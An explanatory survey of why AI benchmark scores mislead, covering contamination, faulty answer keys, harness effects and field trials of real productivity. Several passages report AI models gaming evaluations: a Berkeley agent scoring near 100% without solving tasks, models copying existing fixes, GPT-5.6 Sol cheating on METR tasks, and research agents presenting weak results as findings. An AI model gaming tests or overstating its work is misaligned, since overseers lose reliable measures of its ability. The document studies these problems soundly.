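Leading models mastered school arithmetic long ago, so GSM1k is of little use for judging the models of 2026. Annual competitions provide harder new questions for free. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after the contests took place. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, the exam on which DeepSeek reported R1-Zero's progress, though the best models also performed impressively on newer contests. Contamination alone can't explain how much R1-Zero improved, because the base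 model had already been trained on its data, including any leaked solutions, before the reward training began. Contamination could still have contributed if the reward training made partly memorized solutions easier to produce.

### Practising for the exam

Developers can also give a model an advantage by training it on many similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, and compare more than 50 models to see how much it matters.

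On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models did better than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power. Researchers then gave every model the same brief additional training on examples of the task and tested them again, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement in training efficiency on these two benchmarks had therefore come from better preparation for the format.

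Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who has crammed and a stronger one who hasn't. Someone who prefers the stronger student should let both prepare equally before the exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) applied this correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, and found that model rankings became much more similar across benchmarks. Some of the disagreement between language model rankings therefore comes from unequal preparation, and correcting for it makes the rankings look more like those of the ImageNet years.

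Whether the correction is appropriate depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher choosing a base model to train further should care about performance after practice. A customer will use the model as sold, so an accountant benefits if the developer has already prepared it for tax questions. The correction also requires access to a model's parameters, or at least a service for training it further, and companies don't always offer either for their best models.

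Popular benchmarks do seem to have led developers to change their training, and their models did improve on the tested tasks. But if an older model can match newer ones after a little training on such tasks, the improvement was narrower and easier to achieve than it appeared from the scores.

### Random rewards and remembered questions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should work because a checker tells right answers from wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assigned rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large gain.

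The same rewards often did nothing for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The random rewards can't have taught Qwen any mathematics, so they must have brought out something already there. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code, which it could not run, and did so more often after training. They traced the effect of random rewards to the step that limits how far each update can change the model. Even when the rewards average out to nothing, this limit tends to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to do. Qwen's habits happened to work well on these problems. Part of the gain may also come from presentation, since rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required form raised its score by about 14 points.

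Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that the model had seen the problems before. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of the problems, but for none in a set published after its release. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards improved the model on these problems, while random and inverted rewards did not reliably help.

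That makes contamination a good explanation for at least part of the effect, though the two accounts are compatible. Training would improve a model's answers whether it strengthened a habit of writing code or of recalling familiar solutions. The generated arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways other than novelty, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of novelty.

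Neither study refutes training on verifiable rewards, since correct rewards still did best on MATH-500 and were the only ones that worked on the clean problems. The results are more damaging to a style of research common in 2025, in which a team tried a new reward on a Qwen model, saw MATH-500 scores go up and credited the reward. If random rewards produce most of the same increase, the increase is very weak evidence for the idea being tested. The contaminated benchmark misled the researchers themselves, and its fast feedback let them collect misleading results more quickly.

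Researchers have also looked for contamination without writing new questions. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model pass each full question to a second copy to answer. They then had several copies delete parts of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material before the answering copy saw the combined result. These changes should make a question harder, but several models scored higher on the damaged versions under some settings. The researchers suspect that the scattered fragments triggered recall of the original questions.

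The experiment is too small, and too open to other explanations, to be strong evidence. It used 100 multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Several rewordings may also preserve details that a single rewording loses, which would make the combined version clearer even if memory played no part.

### Averages over many tasks

ImageNet had one task, but language models can attempt almost anything, so developers often combine results from many tasks into one ranking. The method of combining them can determine which model ranks first. Hardt compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Economists who study voting have long known that every method of combining rankings produces some awkward results.

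Suppose a benchmark has three mathematics tasks and two law tasks, and ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win. Model A beats model B on all the mathematics tasks and loses on both law tasks, so A leads with 60% to B's 40%. Then someone adds a weaker model, C, which comes last in mathematics but finishes between B and A on law.

| Model | Wins in mathematics | Wins in law | Share of comparisons won |
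|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% |
| B | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 70% |
| C | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 20% |

B now leads, although A's and B's answers have not changed and C is too weak to compete with either. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way. He also describes a trade-off in which more varied tasks make a benchmark's ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. If all five tasks had ranked the models in the same order, adding C would not have changed the order of A and B.

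Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, because C's results don't affect A's or B's average. But the ranking then depends on how the scores are weighted. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that MMLU has 1,763 questions in its law category and 303 in chemistry. If every question counts equally, a model that is 10 points better at law can be 50 points worse at chemistry and still score higher on the two subjects combined. If each subject counts equally, the same model scores 20 points lower. Neither weighting is wrong, but a single overall score doesn't show which one was used.

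The choice of tasks also affects which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on every possible combination of four tasks. The 70 combinations produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method needs luck as well as merit, since it has to suit the tasks the field happens to have adopted. Their test probably exaggerates the role of luck somewhat, because many of the 55 models were variants of one design, and small random differences can change the winner when models are nearly equal. About 49 of the models never came first, whichever four tasks were chosen. This suggests that a multi-task benchmark can identify a group of strong models fairly dependably, although which model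 ranks first may depend on the tasks the benchmark's creators included.

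## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A model may do worse on new questions because it memorised the old ones, or because either set contains mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, auditors examined the questions, official answers and marking software of several well-known benchmarks, and found some faults that lower scores and others that raise them.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The official answer is wrong | Lowers it |
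| The tests demand details that the task never mentions | Lowers it, unless the model remembers the original solution |
| The tests check too little | Raises it |
| The harness is weak, or the connection to the model fails | Lowers it |
| The developer tuned the harness to the benchmark | Raises it |
| The model got the score without doing the task | Raises it |
| The tasks do not represent the ability in the benchmark's name | None, but readers conclude too much from the score |

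### Software tests that fail correct repairs

Three experts had already reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in an earlier screening for SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked the faults they reported.

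The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 49 of them, the tests required code to match details of the human repair that weren't needed to solve the problem. One task concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The original repair added a function called get_annotation, which the tests load by name but the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things missing from the task description. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests cover three faults that the programmer had repaired together. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other problems.

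The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty tasks it represents are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI had selected tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and such a model is especially likely to fail when the task is defective. Unfairly strict tests should be much rarer among the other 362 tasks, because o3 regularly passed them. However, those tasks may include tests that are too lenient and pass incomplete repairs. Such faults raise scores, and an audit of failures will find few of them, though it will find many of the faults that lower scores.

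OpenAI did find one fault, contamination, that raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one task, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe versions of GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini on every task in the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description, and Gemini needed only the task's identification number.

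GPT-5 had access to the solutions during this questioning and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The results establish that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, because its competitor Anthropic had reported one of the best scores on the benchmark. However, OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own model.

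OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks from public and private code. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well.

This second audit began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review of each flagged task, five engineers judged 249 to be broken. These counts are 27% and 34% of all the tasks, so they are estimates for the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified. If anything, they are too low, because the other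 445 tasks did not get the closer review.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the best model, which passed about 587, must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. The best score therefore partly measured how well a model handled defective tasks.

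### Wrong answers in science and mathematics

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions with short or multiple-choice answers that a program can mark, and says subject experts around the world developed all of them. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used its own AI agent and independent experts to check the official answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

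Again, the percentage applies only to the questions that the auditors examined. The contradicted answers number fewer than 100, or about 4% of the exam. The error rate in other subjects could be higher or lower. Published papers can also be wrong, so a contradicted answer is not necessarily incorrect. But a model that always followed the literature would score no more than about 70% on these 321 questions. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the errors in the answer key.

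The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The selection method made this worse because the exam includes only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is mistaken.

Filtering benchmark questions for difficulty can raise the share that have wrong official answers, and this risk grows as the models used for filtering improve. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the benchmark maker removes every question where the models' answer matches the official one. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. If the models never give the mistaken official answers, all 50 faulty questions remain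 too, and their share rises from 5% to 21%.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though their answers are less open to interpretation. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. On Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems, so a model that answered every original problem correctly would have scored around 62%.

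According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. The errors had made models look weaker than they were, by a large margin for the best ones. Some errors may remain, because a review that relies on AI to flag errors could miss a problem where the models agree with a wrong official answer.

### Harnesses and providers

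Even when a benchmark's answer key is correct, the score depends on how the test is run. The harness made a large difference to early SWE-bench results, and it still does with stronger models. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China. Many published gaps between leading models are smaller than these differences.

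A standard harness is usually good enough for comparing models, but it may leave out tools that a model would have in a commercial product. A developer who builds a special harness for one model can learn more about its full ability, but may also end up tuning the harness to the benchmark. Both scores are valid, but it is misleading for a chart to compare one model's score with a special harness to another's with a standard one.

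The provider, the company that runs the model for the tester, can also affect the result. Anyone with enough computers can run an open model, so several providers often offer the same one. Epoch AI tested popular open models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test, running each model four times through each of several providers and keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers refused requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty or shortened answers. With one provider, OpenAI's open model performed the same at all three reasoning settings because the instruction to change the setting never reached the model.

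Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. Careful testers normally repeat failed requests, so the failures affect their scores less than the experiment suggests. Failed requests still mostly lower scores, and Epoch AI found them more often with a newer model than with an established one. Independent testers want to publish quickly after a launch, when connections are least reliable, so their early scores may be too low. A gap between a company's score and an independent tester's therefore does not prove that the company inflated its own.

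Reported scores often agree with independent results when the test is simple. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points. Developers had reported seven of the scores themselves, and six of those were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The average excess was 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

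This comparison is good evidence against gross inflation of scores on that benchmark, but it could not have detected a small bias, because Epoch AI allowed for an error of two to three points in each of its scores. It also covers only one model per company, on a simple test that gives developers far fewer choices than coding tests do.

### Scores without the work

Marking answers with a program takes little work because the program checks for signs of success, such as passing tests, but a model can sometimes produce those signs without doing the task. In April 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to do this and ran it on eight benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six, about 98% on the seventh and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks.

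The Berkeley team designed its agent to cheat, so the experiment shows that the benchmarks had exploitable weaknesses, but not that any published score depended on them. Evidence that ordinary models cheat has to come from records of their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its AI model rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions from the projects' histories.

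METR (2026) found so much cheating in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a result. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, depended on how METR treated those attempts.

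| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting the tasks on which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, because it may have been able to do some of them without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

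METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. That judgement is sensible, but it means the score contributed little to the conclusion. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the result without changing the model. Any cheating METR failed to detect would raise all three estimates.

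OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

### What the questions measure

A benchmark can have correct answers, a good harness and no cheating, and still not measure the ability its makers claim. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Raji and colleagues objected to treating benchmarks such as ImageNet as measures of general ability, because every dataset is a limited collection that particular people made for particular reasons. The ImageNet contest, for example, includes many breeds of dog,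 though no theory of vision requires them.

Raji and colleagues recommended that researchers make narrower claims and also use other methods, such as studying a model's errors. One reply is that an arbitrary test can still be useful for comparison. Network designs ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on ImageNot, which had little else in common with it. Raji and colleagues' objection still stands, because a ranking that holds on two sets of photographs does not justify the claim that a model can see as people do.

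Four years later, Bean and colleagues looked for the same weakness in language model benchmarks in a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) says 42 researchers took part. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that about half of the benchmarks set out to test abstract qualities, such as reasoning and harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Someone might then take a high score on medical exam questions as evidence of a doctor's expertise, although the exam doesn't test experience or judgement with real patients.

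The review is better evidence about how researchers justify benchmarks than about how well the benchmarks work. A test may measure reasoning well even if its makers never defined the word, but users would have no way to tell whether it does. The review also covers both benchmarks that hardly anyone uses and those that every large developer reports. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

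Another way to examine construct validity is to compare the results of different tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks, using two concepts from measurement theory. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with one another, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. For example, a reasoning test may be measuring recall more than reasoning if its scores across models have a correlation of 0.9 with those of a factual recall test but only 0.6 with those of another reasoning test.

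When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave language models equal preparation, the models' rankings became much more similar across very different benchmarks. This could mean that the models differ mainly in one general ability, so almost any test would rank them accurately, or that the benchmarks do not measure the separate skills they are named for. A researcher choosing the better model may not need to know which explanation is right, but a hospital choosing a model for one medical task would.

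### Repairs, replacements and rankings

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that audits are part of how the system works. Researchers find the errors, repair the benchmark or replace it, and carry on. Faults that affect every model equally also need not change the ranking. A simple formula shows when this is true. If f is the share of faulty tasks, then

published score = (1 − f) × score on sound tasks + f × score on faulty tasks

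Suppose 30% of tasks are faulty, and models A and B solve 80% and 70% of the sound ones. If both fail every faulty task, they score 56% and 49%. Both scores are much too low, but A still leads. Because the faulty tasks don't help distinguish the models, the benchmark needs about 43% more tasks to compare them as precisely as it would if every task were sound. Now suppose B has memorized the original solutions to half of the faulty tasks. Its score rises to 64%, above A's 56%, even though it solves fewer of the sound tasks.

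Wrong answers in a benchmark threaten its rankings less than contamination or cheating, which can help one model more than another. Correcting or removing 42% of FrontierMath's problems, for example, left the ranking similar. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, which makes it less likely that models have memorised them. This protection is not equal for every company, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

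Otherwise harmless faults become important when scores near the top of the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved every task except the 82 known to be faulty would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score when OpenAI published its audit. Once leading models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the difference between their scores comes from the faulty ones.

Benchmark repairs often come late. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure for 18 months before OpenAI's audit, and companies can go on quoting a score after auditors have published a benchmark's faults. OpenAI points out that better models now make errors much easier to find, but a model that can find the errors in a hard benchmark is probably close to solving it. On the day Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on Tier 4.

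Replacement benchmarks can repeat the old mistakes. SWE-bench Pro, for example, again took its tests from real software projects. Programmers wrote those tests to check a particular change, which helps explain why they reject other good solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

Epoch AI has tried to do without human answer keys in a new benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the risk of a wrong official answer, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Google's researchers and others had already translated 50, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Epoch AI says errors may exist.

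Few tasks outside mathematics allow such a strict check. For the rest, OpenAI recommends private tasks written by professionals and marked by trained people. Human markers can accept a good solution that nobody expected and notice when a model has avoided the work. But they are slow and expensive, so developers who rely on them lose much of the quick, cheap feedback that made benchmarks useful for trial and error.

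## Trials and field data on real work

A company that pays for an AI model wants its staff to get more done, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence that they will. Researchers can test this more directly by letting people use AI on a random half of their tasks, asking experts to judge a model's work, or tracking the output of people who have started using AI. These methods often take months, so most of the results below describe models that already had successors when the results were published.

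### Experienced programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

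Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers who forecast the result predicted savings of nearly 40%. At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' expertise and the models' lack of information about unwritten conventions. People who know a million lines of code well probably have the least to gain from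 an assistant without that knowledge. The slowdown doesn't rule out large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Trial and programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
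| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem for this kind of trial that grows as AI becomes more useful. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The overall saving is 27.5%, but if the programmer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true benefit.

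Surveys avoid that problem, but they depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

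### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved when a patch passes its tests, but in a real project a maintainer, a programmer responsible for the project, must also accept the patch. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and most had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

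Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted rate = 34% accepted ÷ 68% of human patches accepted = 50%

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported fault. The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because maintainers might have recognised a few of the human patches. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR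 does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of these tasks, between 60 and 63 of 95, but the review found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. A customer who compared only the scores would have missed this difference.

The study is strong evidence that scores overstated how much usable code these models wrote, but weak evidence that newer models improved less than their scores suggest. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

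### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and then mainly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released during this period.

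Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, with a gain of about 12% coming immediately and the rest building up with use. Estimates of the average gain since adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and two of the methods could not clearly rule out zero gain.

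A study by He and colleagues found little sign that developers met the company's target for more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, as Goodhart's law would predict. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when individuals adopted AI, not when the company announced its target. However, none of the study's checks measured how much the additional code accomplished.

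The extra code also needed reviewing. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but code that is hard to maintain might not cause trouble for years.

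Open-source AI projects show a milder version of this pattern, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). 

Across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap.

### From more code to more software

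Programmers can write much more code without finishing many more programs. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers after they adopted AI tools. The team matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a current developer who appeared not to use AI might be using it privately. The table gives the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

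| Weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while interactive agents such as Claude Code write and edit whole files. A release is a version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. The standard errors imply 95% intervals for the increase in releases of about 2% to 18% with autocomplete and 15% to 25% with interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues estimate that all generations of tools together, including agents that work unsupervised, raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%.

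Developers may adopt a new tool just as they become busier, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, the team applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of AI's apparent effect could therefore have other causes, but probably not most of it. The data cover only public code, and the figures for releases cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

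Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two kinds of work, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version with one stage shows the consequence. If X is the amount of code and H the amount of later human work, both relative to their starting levels, and the two matter equally, then

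output = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, if the amount of code triples and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Higher coding benchmark scores would therefore soon stop leading to more software unless AI also sped up the later stages.

The team also found that more new applications appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. Many of the new programs may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

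### Research questions without an answer key

Research is harder to score automatically, because part of the job is to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or memorised them in training. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

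The researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness had similar results.

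Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach after months of work on it. Still, bias alone can't easily explain the low grades, which contrast with agents' success on research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models train faster. Agents can try thousands of variations when each one gets a score, but that doesn't help them recognise a poor choice of experiment.

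### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

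Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the main measure showed no sign of a benefit. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, the expected difference would have been only about 1.4 standard errors.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In an analysis added after the trial, the team combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before stopping, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Written tests do not measure whether a person can carry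 out a procedure by hand, or whether a beginner will notice that a model's advice is wrong.

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR had estimated that models' time horizon on software tasks was doubling every 89 days. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown about sixfold between the trial's first day and the publication of its results. Laboratory skills may improve much more slowly than software skills, but a government that relied on such trials would always be judging the previous generation of models.

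### Why scores and usefulness differ

The most directly supported explanation is that benchmarks leave out parts of the job. The maintainers in METR's study judged the same patches that the tests had marked, so neither slow adoption nor outdated models can account for the difference. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified's set-up realistic because the model is given the same code and problem description as a maintainer would be, but METR's result suggests that the marking is less realistic than the task. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham gave a similar explanation for the small economic effect of high GPQA scores. The studies by Kirgis and Hong and their colleagues also fit, because choosing experiments and handling cells were central to the work but are largely absent from automatically scored tests.

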